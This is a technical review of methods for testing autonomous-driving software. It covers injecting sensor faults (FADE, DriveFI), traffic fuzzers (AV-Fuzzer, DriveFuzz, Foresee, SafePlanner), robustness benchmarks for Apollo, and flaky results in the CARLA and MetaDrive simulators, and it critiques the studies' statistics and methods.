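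Longer faults were dangerous even without such careful timing. When the researchers held the throttle at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames (four seconds), the car could not always recover. This may help explain why random sampling did so much better in FADE, where a tilted LiDAR stays tilted for the whole drive.

### What DriveFI and a genetic search each miss

DriveFI's network assumes that the car's next state depends only on its previous state and the recorded variables, that these relationships don't change during a drive, and that they are all linear. Driving software is often not linear. For example, a planner may switch abruptly from following a vehicle to overtaking it, which a weighted sum can't represent. The network also predicts only one step ahead, or about 0.13 seconds, and the stopping distance calculation assumes a flat road and tyres that don't skid.

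The predictions were still right 82% of the time, but this figure covers only the faults that DriveFI selected. Nobody simulated the other 294,639, so we don't know how many hazards it missed. Finding out would take many simulations, because even if 1,000 randomly chosen faults from that group all proved harmless, nearly 900 of the rest could still be dangerous.

The safety margin also excludes some ordinary driving. Jha and colleagues define the margin without counting the distance that a vehicle ahead needs to stop. A car that follows another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres has a margin of −10 metres, although many people drive this way. DriveFI would skip every fault at that moment, much as FADE skips scenarios in which the healthy car breaks a rule.

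| | DriveFI | FADE's genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Source code, to find and corrupt variables | Sensor data and recorded vehicle movements |
| Preparation | A graph of the software and many training runs | A fault model and one fault-free run per scenario |
| Best suited to | Brief errors in single values | Lasting faults of adjustable strength |
| Likely to miss | Delayed effects and abrupt changes of plan | Dangerous instances unlike those it has tried |

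DriveFI couldn't use FADE's faults directly, because its network has a node for the distance to an obstacle but none for a pattern of raindrops. Someone would first have to work out how the raindrops change the distance. A tester could combine the methods by using DriveFI to find critical moments and then starting a sensor fault at those moments. Jha and colleagues suggest something similar for random processor faults.

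### Fuzzers that change the traffic

Several of the same researchers then applied the safety margin to traffic. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) injects no faults into the ego vehicle and uses a genetic algorithm to choose when other vehicles accelerate, brake or change lanes. Each manoeuvre is a gene, and the search favours scenarios with the lowest minimum safety margin during the drive. The probabilities of mutation and crossover are 0.3 and 0.4. FADE uses the same two numbers as thresholds that a random draw must exceed, so its probabilities are 70% and 60%, perhaps by accident.

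When a scenario comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search. It fills a new population with copies of that scenario, doubles the mutation rate and searches for five generations before returning to the main search. If the scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those that differ most from everything it has tried. Choosing them takes little computation because AV-Fuzzer compares the planned paths of the other vehicles without simulating them.

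In 20 hours of testing on Apollo, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations. A method based on reinforcement learning found five in the same time, and random traffic produced one.

A safety margin is little help in detecting a skid on an empty road, so DriveFuzz (2022) also counts hard braking, hard turns and loss of grip, as described in the first section. To justify this, Kim and colleagues cite US government reports that attribute 52% of fatal accidents with known causes to reckless or clumsy driving, and note that insurers use similar measures to set premiums. By publication, developers had confirmed ten of the bugs DriveFuzz found.

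DriveFuzz's score counts frames rather than events, so at 20 frames a second, a car loses 20 points for one second of hard braking. If the weight for distance is 1, it loses only 2 for passing half a metre from a pedestrian. A test in which the car brakes hard to avoid a child can therefore look much more promising than one in which it nearly hits a child without braking.

Other fuzzers try to run fewer simulations by predicting which scenarios are worth simulating. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* presents AutoFuzz, which trains a neural network to pick out scenarios that are likely to end in a violation. Suppose 2% of candidate scenarios would end in a violation, and the network selects 10% of all candidates, including four-fifths of that 2%. Then 16% of the simulated scenarios end in a violation, eight times the rate without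 the network. However, AutoFuzz never simulates the remaining fifth, which may be the violations least like those it has already found.

SimADFuzz (2024) also uses predicted violations to select scenarios. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimADFuzz uses the distances between vehicles when it mutates a scenario, which makes the vehicles more likely to interact.

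### Foresee: rerunning the near misses

Naziri and colleagues' own tool, Foresee, builds on the idea of searching around near misses. It starts with a drive that ended without a collision and looks for moments when another vehicle came within 10 metres or a pedestrian within 50. It ranks these moments by whether the two paths crossed, or would have crossed if the ego vehicle's speed or rate of turn had been slightly different. Then it reruns only the few seconds around each of the riskiest moments, with changes to the nearest road user. For example, it may replace a car with a different model or change how the car steers.

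In tests on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, Foresee ran up to four ten-second clips per drive and four variants of each, causing 94 collisions on average. Clips chosen at random caused 33, and clips chosen by SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar camera images, caused 65. An exhaustive search that centred a clip on every second of every drive caused 233, but it found only 3.5 collisions an hour, compared with Foresee's 14.6.

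Naziri and colleagues also tried Foresee on drives in which DriveFuzz had caused no violation. Over two rounds with InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures and Foresee found 31 more. This is good evidence that DriveFuzz discards drives that come close to failure.

It is less clear how many of these collisions reveal a weakness in the driving software. Naziri and colleagues describe the changes as slight, but Foresee can choose any steering angle that the simulator accepts, so a neighbouring car could swing sharply into the ego vehicle. Sideways collisions were the most common kind. The researchers classify collisions by what the ego vehicle hit and from which side, but not by who caused them.

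Clips may also differ from the moments in the original drive that they recreate. Foresee restores each road user's position, direction and model, but Naziri and colleagues don't mention restoring speeds or the driving software's record of what it was tracking. Software that had tracked a cyclist for ten seconds in the original drive might have to detect the cyclist again in the clip.

### When 520 failures have 15 causes

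In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DriveFuzz, used knowledge of the code to choose their tests. Apollo's planner sorts every situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, and uses different code for each. The researchers found 80 possible transitions between these types and could test 30 of them. They combined those 30 with 32 ways one other vehicle might get in the way, and used a genetic algorithm to vary that vehicle's position, movement and speed.

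SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions, cars that stopped for no good reason and failed emergency stops. The researchers used the planner's internal messages to sort these into 156 groups, then traced the groups to 15 causes.

One of those causes was a limit on the distance between lanes. Apollo plans a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no further apart than half their combined width plus 30 centimetres, which is 3.8 metres for lanes 3.5 metres wide. On the test map, the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart, so Apollo stayed in its lane without a warning and never reached its destination. SafePlanner recorded 50 hazardous behaviours of this kind. Counting them as 50 separate findings would overstate how much a tester had learned, because the main lesson was that the limit was 8 centimetres too small.

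The size of a group is also a poor guide to its importance. The largest group had 88 cases, in which the car failed to turn at an intersection. The smallest had only two, but in both the car hit a stationary vehicle. Apollo had detected the vehicle reliably at about 20 metres and had room to stop, but the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented full braking. If fuzzers were scored by the number of failing cases they found, one that found only the 88 failed turns would score 44 times as high as one that found only the two collisions.

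Kim, Han and colleagues checked part of their analysis by patching four of the causes. The patches eliminated the failures from those causes, which made up 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours, and the researchers noticed no side effects. The other 11 causes are less certain. One group contains every collision with a vehicle that cut in while Apollo was neither borrowing a lane nor edging around an obstacle. Because the group is defined by a situation, several different errors could have caused its collisions.

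Li and colleagues sorted AV-Fuzzer's first 13 violations into five types. They ran it for another 180 hours and found 46 more violations, but no new types. AV-Fuzzer was still clearly the best of the three methods, since the reinforcement learning method found two types in the full 200 hours and random traffic found one.

An estimate can help a tester decide when to stop. If violations are roughly independent, the chance that the next one has a new cause is about the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of violations. SafePlanner found every cause at least twice, so the estimate is zero. This suggests that more tests of the same kind would reveal few new causes. Apollo may still have more than 15 weaknesses, because SafePlanner left out 50 of the 80 transitions and never used more than one other vehicle. A guided search also breaks the independence assumption, because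 it deliberately returns to failures it has already found.

### Which fuzzer is best?

Developers of fuzzers usually test them with their own starting scenarios and definitions of a violation. For instance, DriveFuzz reports speeding as soon as the car exceeds the limit, while the later TM-Fuzzer allows an extra 2 kilometres per hour. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Yang, Zhou and Chen gave five fuzzers the same starting scenarios, the same rules and ten hours per run. The table shows the average number of unique violations on two CARLA maps.

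| System and map | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Town01 | 34 | 63 | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| InterFuser, Town05 | 63 | 63 | 26.5 | 116 | 65.5 |
| Autoware, Town01 | 20.5 | 23 | 17.5 | 33 | 36 |

With InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz did much better on Town01 and TM-Fuzzer did much better on Town05. TM-Fuzzer adds vehicles near the ego vehicle during the drive, and the researchers think this works better on Town05's multi-lane roads. The difference between the towns is probably real, because TM-Fuzzer found similar numbers of violations with both sets of starting scenarios: 54 with each set on Town01, and 113 and 119 on Town05.

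Yang and colleagues also conclude that the starting scenarios matter within a single map. In their most striking example, SAMOTA found 10 violations with one set of scenarios and 50 with another when testing LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the scenarios from luck, because each fuzzer ran only once on each combination of driving system and starting set. The study took 500 hours, which is just enough for five fuzzers to spend ten hours on each of the ten combinations. Repeating both of SAMOTA's runs a few times would show whether the gap persists.

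The study's definition of "unique" is another problem. Two violations count as duplicates if they are of the same type and happen within 30 metres and ten seconds of each other. A steering error that makes the car cut every corner could therefore produce at least 22 unique violations in Town05, which has 22 junctions. Two collisions at the same junction could count as one violation even if unrelated errors caused them.

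Yang and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the map the car has visited, partly because fuzzers that covered more of it in their study tended to find more unique violations. The counting rule explains some of that relationship, since a car that visits more places can repeat the same mistake in more places.

Many of the violations TM-Fuzzer found weren't the car's fault. In a sample of 100, other road users caused 12 of the 34 collisions. Yang and colleagues then wrote stricter rules, under which a collision doesn't count if something hits the car from behind, and a lane violation doesn't count if the car returns to its lane within five seconds. In a new test, these rules cut the number of reports from 36 to 16 and the number of false alarms from 22 to 2. The five-second rule seems too generous, though. At 15 metres per second, a car could drive nearly 75 metres in the wrong lane without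 being reported, as long as it didn't hit anything.

It would be better to count causes instead, but that takes a lot of work. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of it in *Bug2Scenario*. Their tool uses a language model to describe how a failure happened, then generates new scenarios that should fail for the same reason. In one example, a car collided with another road user whose path crossed its own. The new scenario ended in the same kind of collision when the language model was given a description of the crossing paths, but it ended with the car running a red light when the model was told only that there had been a collision.

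The overall improvement was small. The share of scenarios that clearly preserved the original cause rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Cao and colleagues included borderline cases, the increase was 10.6 points, which is more convincing. People still had to review the results, because two collisions can have different causes, and the same cause can produce a collision in one run and a near miss in another.

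Repairing failures can give stronger evidence that they are related than describing them does. If one patch makes 50 failures disappear, they very probably had something in common. FusED relies on similar reasoning when it replaces the fusion method. For sensor faults, a developer could make one change to the software, such as adding a check for misaligned sensors, then rerun all the violations that a fuzzer had found and count how many the change prevented.

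### Searching for faults and traffic together

FADE changes the fault while the traffic scenario stays fixed, and the traffic fuzzers do the reverse. Some failures occur only when a particular fault is combined with a particular scenario. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and a tilted LiDAR hides the vehicle ahead until it is 20 metres away. If that vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres while the car brakes to match its speed, so they don't collide. If the vehicle is stationary, the car needs 40 metres to stop and crashes. A car without the fault detects the stationary vehicle at 50 metres and stops in time. A search that changed only the tilt while the vehicle ahead was moving might never find this crash, and neither would a search that changed only the traffic around a car without the fault.

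A joint search would have to cover a much larger space. Ten values for each of the two tilt angles give 100 combinations, and adding four traffic parameters with ten values each gives a million.

It would also need more fault-free runs. FADE can compare 40 instances of a fault with one fault-free run because they share a scenario, which makes 41 drives. If each instance had its own traffic, the tester would need 80 drives, or 440 with ten fault-free runs per scenario to rule out chance.

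The score would have to change too. A search that only looked for crashes would drift towards traffic in which any car would crash, with or without the fault. The score should instead reward a large difference between the healthy car's safety margin and the faulty car's. FADE already subtracts one time to collision from the other. This makes no difference while the traffic stays fixed, but it would separate dangerous faults from dangerous traffic if the traffic varied.

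Working in two stages would take less time. A traffic fuzzer could first collect demanding scenarios that the fault-free car handles with a few metres to spare, and a fault search could then use those scenarios. Short clips like Foresee's would save more time, since a ten-second clip took about 30 seconds to run. The tester would have to avoid the closest near misses, because almost any disturbance turns those into crashes.

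None of the tools discussed in this section searches over faults and traffic together. Kim and colleagues mention that DriveFuzz could be extended to sensor attacks by adding them to the things it mutates, and sensor faults could presumably be added the same way. DriveFuzz would then also need a fault-free run of each scenario.

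## What the tests of Baidu Apollo found

Tian and colleagues injected each of FADE's 24 faults into Apollo in the SORA-SVL simulator. For each fault, they generated 100 scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections, in which other vehicles changed lanes, overtook or parked, and pedestrians walked along or across the road. They ran the whole experiment ten times, varying the traffic details each time. The table shows the average number of safety violations per run, with the camera faults split into a more harmful and a less harmful half.

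| Camera, more harmful | Violations | Camera, less harmful | Violations | LiDAR | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | White balance shift | 9.4 | Deflection (tilt) | 95.0 |
| Internal scatter (colour noise) | 33.3 | Ice | 2.7 | Displacement | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Dust | 1.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Occlusion | 25.8 | Deflection (tilt) | 0.6 | Rain and snow pollution | 85.8 |
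| Blur | 25.0 | Displacement | 0.6 | Crosstalk | 78.6 |
| External scatter (mud spots) | 24.9 | Brightness change | 0.5 | Strong light interference | 65.7 |
| Snow grains | 22.6 | Internal dirt | 0.4 | Beam loss | 60.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Mist | 0.2 | Line fault | 51.0 |

On average, LiDAR faults caused 77 violations and camera faults caused 14. Even the least harmful LiDAR fault, noise from the sensor's internal circuits, caused more violations than the worst camera fault.

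### What the numbers count

The paper doesn't state the unit, but the numbers are almost certainly scenarios out of 100. If they were counts of violating instances in scenarios that passed FADE's threshold of more than five, each such scenario would add at least six, yet the total for mist never rose above 1 in any of the ten runs. If they were counts of all violating instances, without the threshold, harmful faults should have produced totals well above 100, because each search tries at least a dozen instances, but the highest total in the paper's tables is 99.

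A score of 95 for the tilted LiDAR therefore means that in 95 of 100 scenarios, the search found at least six tilts that led to a violation. It does not mean that a tilted LiDAR has a 95% chance of causing one. A tilted camera may have caused one to five violations in each of many scenarios without raising its score of 0.6.

The totals were fairly stable over the ten runs. The total for overexposure, for example, ranged from 22 to 34. Tian and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that the faults have "predictable and deterministic" effects. Totals can be stable even when individual results are unpredictable, as with the number of heads in 100 coin tosses.

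### Tilted cameras and tilted LiDARs

Tian and colleagues explain the gap between 0.6 for a tilted camera and 95 for a tilted LiDAR by what Apollo uses each sensor for. The camera mainly helps to identify objects, and a lorry is still recognisable if the whole picture shifts by one degree. The LiDAR supplies positions and distances, so tilting it makes everything far ahead appear too high or too low. The camera can't easily correct this error because it doesn't measure depth.

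This is plausible, but the experiment measured only how the car drove, and the paper doesn't report what Apollo's perception module detected during these runs. The software may have lost the vehicle ahead, put it in the wrong place, or detected an obstacle that wasn't there. A LiDAR that leaned forward could cause the last of these errors, because the road ahead would appear to rise. The paper gives one total for all four of FADE's rules, so the 95 could include many cars that stopped for imaginary obstacles.

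Another possible source of error is a filter that discards LiDAR points outside the mapped road area. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes this filter, but it seems to document an older version of the software. A one-degree tilt moves a point 40 metres ahead by less than a centimetre horizontally, so the filter probably explains little of the error caused by tilting. It could matter more when the LiDAR is displaced, because a pedestrian at the kerb might then appear to be outside the mapped area.

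The camera and LiDAR tilts may also have differed in size. Tian and colleagues describe the camera's misalignment as slight but publish no limits for either sensor. If the camera could tilt by up to half a degree and the LiDAR by up to five, that difference would explain much of the contrast in results.

The simulator may also help explain why tilting the camera changed little. If Apollo's camera networks work less well on rendered images than on real ones, the camera may have added little to the fused estimate even without a fault. But the 34.2 violations from a broken lens show that the camera mattered in some scenarios. A run with the camera switched off would help show how much Apollo relied on it.

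### Why mist is harmless and a crack is not

The other camera faults fall into two groups. Cracks, colour noise, blur, mud, snow and anything that covers the lens caused violations in 23 to 34 scenarios, usually when a nearby road user changed speed or direction. Dust, mist, internal dirt and small changes in brightness caused hardly any. Tian and colleagues propose that the first group destroys outlines and textures that Apollo needs to recognise objects, whereas the second only softens the image.

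Ice doesn't fit this explanation well. The paper groups it with heavy snow as something that builds up on the lens and blocks a lot of light, but snow caused violations in 22.6 scenarios and ice in only 2.7. Elsewhere, the paper lists ice among the slight distortions that Apollo tolerates. The simulated ice may have been thin. A direct test would count the vehicles that the camera network misses under each fault, then check whether those counts predict the violations.

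### Wrong colours at traffic lights

A LiDAR can't correct a mistake about the colour of a traffic light. According to *Traffic Light Perception*, a page of Apollo's documentation, a neural network takes the part of the camera image around a light and computes the probabilities that the light is red, yellow, green or black. Apollo accepts the most probable colour if its probability is high enough.

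A white balance shift, which tints the whole image, caused violations in 9.4 scenarios. Tian and colleagues trace them to two errors. With a light red tint, Apollo misclassified green lights as red, stopped at the intersection and held up traffic. With a light yellow tint, it misclassified yellow lights as green and drove on, even if it had not yet reached the stop line.

The yellow-light error doesn't clearly meet the criteria of FADE's oracle, whose traffic rule covers only speeding and running a red light. Driving through on yellow should count as an error only if the light turned red before the car crossed the line, or if the car also hit or obstructed someone.

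The score of 9.4 probably understates the problem, because a colour shift can cause these errors only where there is a traffic light, and many of the scenarios took place elsewhere. The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios with traffic lights, but if 20 of the 100 had them, the fault would have caused violations in nearly half of those 20.

### When both sensors fail together

Fusion helps if one sensor still has the information that the other has lost. A high beam causes both overexposure and strong light interference, and may prevent both sensors from detecting a pedestrian beside the headlights. Tian and colleagues found that this combination caused significantly more violations, and they attribute the increase to both sensors losing the same information.

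They show the totals for combined faults as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers. A simple calculation indicates how large the increase should be to support their explanation. Overexposure alone caused violations in 28.1 scenarios and strong light on the LiDAR alone in 65.7. If those two sets of scenarios overlapped only by chance, about 75 of 100 would fail with at least one of the faults:

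1 − (1 − 0.281) × (1 − 0.657) = 0.75

The combination would therefore cause about 75 violations even if the two faults never made each other worse. A total well above that would be good evidence that losing both sensors at once does extra harm. Counting the scenarios that fail with both faults but with neither alone would be even better.

Adding a fault did not always increase the number of scenarios with violations. Rain on both the lens and the LiDAR caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, while rain and snow pollution on the LiDAR alone caused them in 85.8. The LiDAR-only fault probably caused more because it includes snow and mud, which can block more light than water. The combination may also have been harder to search, because it had more parameters to adjust but the search still started with only four instances.

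### Did Apollo adapt to an ageing LiDAR?

Tian and colleagues conclude that Apollo tolerates an ageing LiDAR better than outside interference. Beam loss and line faults, the two faults they associate with ageing, caused violations in 60.8 and 51 scenarios respectively, while the four kinds of interference caused them in 65.7 to 87.4. But Apollo still failed in more than half of all scenarios with either ageing fault, which is poor tolerance, and beam loss caused violations in nearly as many scenarios as strong light. The ageing faults may also have ranked lower because their settings were milder.

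The paper then suggests that because sensors age slowly, Apollo can adjust by giving the LiDAR less weight as its data get worse. The experiment didn't test this. FADE injected sensors that were already worn instead of ageing them over a series of drives, and the paper doesn't report the weights that Apollo gave each sensor.

A test of whether Apollo adapts to gradual beam loss could compare two simulated cars that both end up with 30% of their laser beams missing, one losing them gradually over many drives and the other all at once. If Apollo adapts, the first car should have fewer violations. To adapt, Apollo would have to carry its adjustments over from one drive to the next, and the paper doesn't identify any part of the software that does so.

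### Comparison with an existing benchmark

Tian and colleagues compared FADE's fault models with the corruption routines from *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023). They connected 12 of the 14 routines to Apollo and tested them with the same scenarios and search as the fault models. The table shows the results for those 12.

| Benchmark corruption | Violations | FADE fault | Violations |
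|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness increase | 9.6 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Darkness | 0.4 | Lens brightness change | 0.5 |
| Image noise | 18.6 | Internal scatter | 33.3 |
| Motion and defocus blur | 18.5 | Blur | 25.0 |
| Gaussian noise in the point cloud | 41.1 | Line fault | 51.0 |
| Impulse noise in the point cloud | 60.5 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Signal loss | 50.6 | Beam loss | 60.8 |
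| Fog | 0.3 | Mist | 0.2 |
| Rain | 25.8 | Rain on lens and LiDAR | 38.7 |
| Spatial misalignment | 52.5 | Deflection and displacement | 95.9 |

FADE's faults caused more violations than the benchmark's in eight of the ten rows, and the other two rows are nearly equal. The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. In the ten runs with misaligned sensors, FADE's version always caused at least 93 violations, compared with at most 59 for the benchmark's.

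A fault model is good if it corrupts the data as the real fault would, which this comparison didn't measure. A high count is not a good measure of this, because a routine that turned every image black and deleted every LiDAR point would probably produce a higher count than either set, and a developer would learn very little about rain from it.

The paired faults also differ in ways unrelated to quality. The benchmark's misalignment only rotates the sensor, by at most 2 degrees around each axis, while FADE's both rotates and shifts it, with unpublished limits. FADE's tilt and shift each caused more than 90 violations on their own, so either could explain the gap. In the rain row, the benchmark simulates rain falling through the air, while FADE puts water on the sensors, and a car in a downpour would probably face both.

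The benchmark is more realistic in some ways. Gao and colleagues simulated the same rainfall for both sensors, at 10, 25 or 50 millimetres an hour. They also trained classifiers to distinguish real rain and fog from clear weather, which then recognised 98.0% of the simulated rain and 98.6% of the fog. This is a fairly weak test, because exaggerated rain might pass it easily, but the FADE paper reports no similar check of its corrupted sensor data.

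The comparison left out two routines, lens distortion and a delay between the sensors. The delay might have caused many violations. In tests of two object trackers, Gao and colleagues found that LiDAR data arriving 0.3 seconds late reduced performance by nearly 60%, while an equal delay in the camera data reduced it by 10% to 20%.

### Detecting objects is not the same as driving safely

Gao and colleagues originally used the benchmark to test seven perception systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. They divided each system's performance on corrupted data by its performance on clean data, so a score of 1 means no loss. Fog lowered the scores most by far, to an average of 0.29. But when Tian and colleagues injected the benchmark's fog into Apollo, it caused violations in only 0.3 of 100 scenarios.

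Apollo may handle fog better than the seven systems, or the simulated fog may have been thinner. The definition of success also matters. In the object detection tests, a system had to draw a box around each car, and the volume that box shared with the true box had to be at least 70% of the two boxes' combined volume. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size fails if it is 80 centimetres too far forward. A driving system that misplaced a vehicle 40 metres ahead by that much would still have plenty of time to brake. Perception scores can therefore make a fault look much more dangerous than it is on the road.

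Average scores can also hide dangerous faults. If a system fails to detect one pedestrian in a thousand, its average score hardly changes, but the car may kill someone if that pedestrian is in front of it.

### Other fusion designs

Results from other systems match only part of Apollo's pattern. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu (2023) reports that the way leading fusion methods combined data tended to make them fail when the LiDAR failed. All seven systems in Gao and colleagues' study failed completely without LiDAR data, but only three failed completely without camera data.

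With partial losses, however, six of the seven systems suffered more from missing camera pixels than from missing LiDAR points. Image noise also did more harm on average than point cloud noise in these systems, whereas in Apollo both kinds of LiDAR noise caused more violations than camera noise.

Changing the fusion method can greatly raise a system's score. CLOCs, one of the seven systems, scored zero when it lost all camera data. Gao and colleagues added a path that let confident LiDAR detections bypass the normal fusion step, and the score rose to about 0.94. The change did not help when the LiDAR was lost.

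Apollo's fusion has probably also changed. Apollo's older documentation lists LiDAR and radar, but not the camera, as the sources for 3D obstacle detection. FADE's results therefore apply to the version that Tian and colleagues tested, and a developer would need to repeat the tests after a major update.

*MSC-Bench* (2025) covers more designs, testing six object detection methods and four methods that build maps of the road under 16 kinds of corruption. Like the two earlier benchmarks, it measures perception but not how a car would drive with the corrupted data.

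### Other driving systems

Yuan and Kurdahi tested two driving systems on their bench with real computing hardware. One is modular, with a perception network, a learned planner and a conventional controller. The other, PilotNet, is an end-to-end network that turns front-camera images into steering commands. They dropped a share of the camera frames and measured how often each system completed its task.

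| System | Task | 1% of frames dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Modular | Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Modular | Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| PilotNet | Following a lane | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet | Sharp turn | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

Engineers prepared the tests behind these figures by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi also had a language model write versions of the tests. Overtaking was again the most sensitive task, with 62.3% success when 10% of frames were missing.

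FADE's totals may depend on its mix of manoeuvres, because failure rates can differ widely between tasks. With 10% of frames missing, the modular system failed in about 6% of the runs in which it followed a vehicle and 45% of those in which it overtook one. A set of 80 following and 20 overtaking scenarios would give about 14 failures, and the reverse mix would give about 38. FADE's 100 scenarios also combine easy and difficult manoeuvres, and the paper doesn't break down the violations by manoeuvre. Faults could rank very differently for a fleet that drives mostly on highways than for one that drives mostly in cities.

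On sharp turns, missing frames degraded PilotNet's driving slightly more than the modular system's. This is weak evidence about end-to-end driving in general, because PilotNet is a simple network for keeping a car in its lane. It has no LiDAR that could fail or compensate for a bad camera, and Yuan and Kurdahi did not test it on overtaking. Testing FADE's faults on an end-to-end system that uses both cameras and LiDAR would be more informative. The method would need little change, because FADE only corrupts the sensor data and records how the vehicles move.

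## When the same simulated test gives different results

FADE compares every faulty run of a scenario with a single fault-free run, which it treats as the car's normal behavior in that scenario. But the same scenario, sensors and software can produce a safe drive in one simulation and a collision in the next. Software testers call a test flaky if its result changes this way. In a flaky scenario, a violation in the faulty run may have nothing to do with the fault.

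### Where the differences come from

CARLA and LGSVL both run on game engines, whose developers care more about a smooth picture than about repeatable results. To save time, an engine splits its work among many processor cores, and the pieces can finish in a different order in each run. The order matters because computers round numbers. With 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding makes results differ only if something changes the order, because the same sum in the same order always has the same error.

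A busy processor makes such changes more likely and can also delay messages between the simulator and the modules of the driving software. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) reports that 30 repeats of an identical simulation gave varying results even without sensor noise. The paper attributes this partly to programs that run without waiting for each other and take varying amounts of time.

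The driving software can add randomness of its own, for example if a planner samples possible paths at random. Testers can usually control this by fixing the random seed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found no randomness in the neural networks of two driving systems when they ran the networks in isolation. Even without randomness, driving software may brake for one image but not for a slightly different one.

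### Deviations of up to 59 centimetres

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA without any driving software. They scripted six scenarios at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times with a fixed time step, while other programs put an artificial load of up to 95% on the processors. They recorded each road user's position every 0.1 seconds and calculated its standard deviation across the repeats. The table shows the largest standard deviation for any road user at any moment.

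| Scenario | All results | Load of 75% or less, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Since these are standard deviations, single runs may have deviated by more than 59 centimetres. About five seconds after the collision with the pedestrian, even the car that was not involved began to vary between runs. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision and keeping the load at 75% or below. The limit on load matters to anyone who runs several simulations on one computer to save time.

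After a collision, later events can't change FADE's verdict, because one violation is enough to decide it. The collision could still distort FADE's path deviation score if the recording continues.

Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were almost identical and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. With only ten runs, a tester would have had a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

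### From centimetres to different verdicts

Unlike scripted cars, which keep to their paths, driving software reacts to what happens around it, and its reactions can turn a small difference between runs into a large one. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network that uses a camera and LiDAR. In 40 of them (31%), the number of violations changed between runs. At one four-way junction, the ego vehicle met a red car and sometimes got through safely, sometimes hit it, and sometimes ended up in a deadlock. In one run, it tried to drive out of the deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

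*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 extension by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short scenarios, each built around one dangerous event. Of these, 96 (44%) were flaky. The increase doesn't show that CARLA had become less repeatable, because the scenarios were different too.

Both percentages overstate the problem for a tester who only needs to know whether a run was safe. The researchers counted a scenario as flaky if it ended with one collision in some runs and two in others, even though it failed every time. In the flakiest scenario of 2025, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but a measurement error made CARLA report anything from zero to five collisions. But ten runs can miss flakiness, because a scenario with a 5% chance of an unusual result in each run has a 60% chance of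 giving ten identical results.

In the extended study, the number of collisions with other vehicles and the number of times the car drove too slowly varied most, while the numbers of red-light violations and collisions with pedestrians hardly varied. If the same holds for FADE's set-up, a single run shows much more reliably whether the car obeys traffic lights than whether it hits another car.

To find out when the runs diverged, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the recorded sensor data and driving commands step by step. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the first difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, so most of the divergence began while the simulator was setting up the scene. They also report that the similarity of two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but small differences can produce a figure that low. Their measure multiplies the similarities of all the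 items recorded so far, at 40 items a second. If every item were 99.5% similar, the product after 12 seconds would be 9%.

MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave much more consistent results with a different driving program. None of 200 scenarios was flaky in the 2025 study, and only three of 1,000 were in the extension. The earlier result depended on explicitly resetting MetaDrive before each scenario, which Osikowicz and colleagues did after noticing that it did not reset properly between scenarios. Testers who run scenarios one after another in any simulator should check for the same problem.

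Amini and colleagues covered more combinations of simulator and driving software. They ran each test ten times and checked whether the car kept to its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and from fixed objects, and reached its destination. The table shows the share of tests in which the verdict on a requirement changed between runs, from the least flaky requirement to the most flaky.

| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Changed verdicts |
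|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
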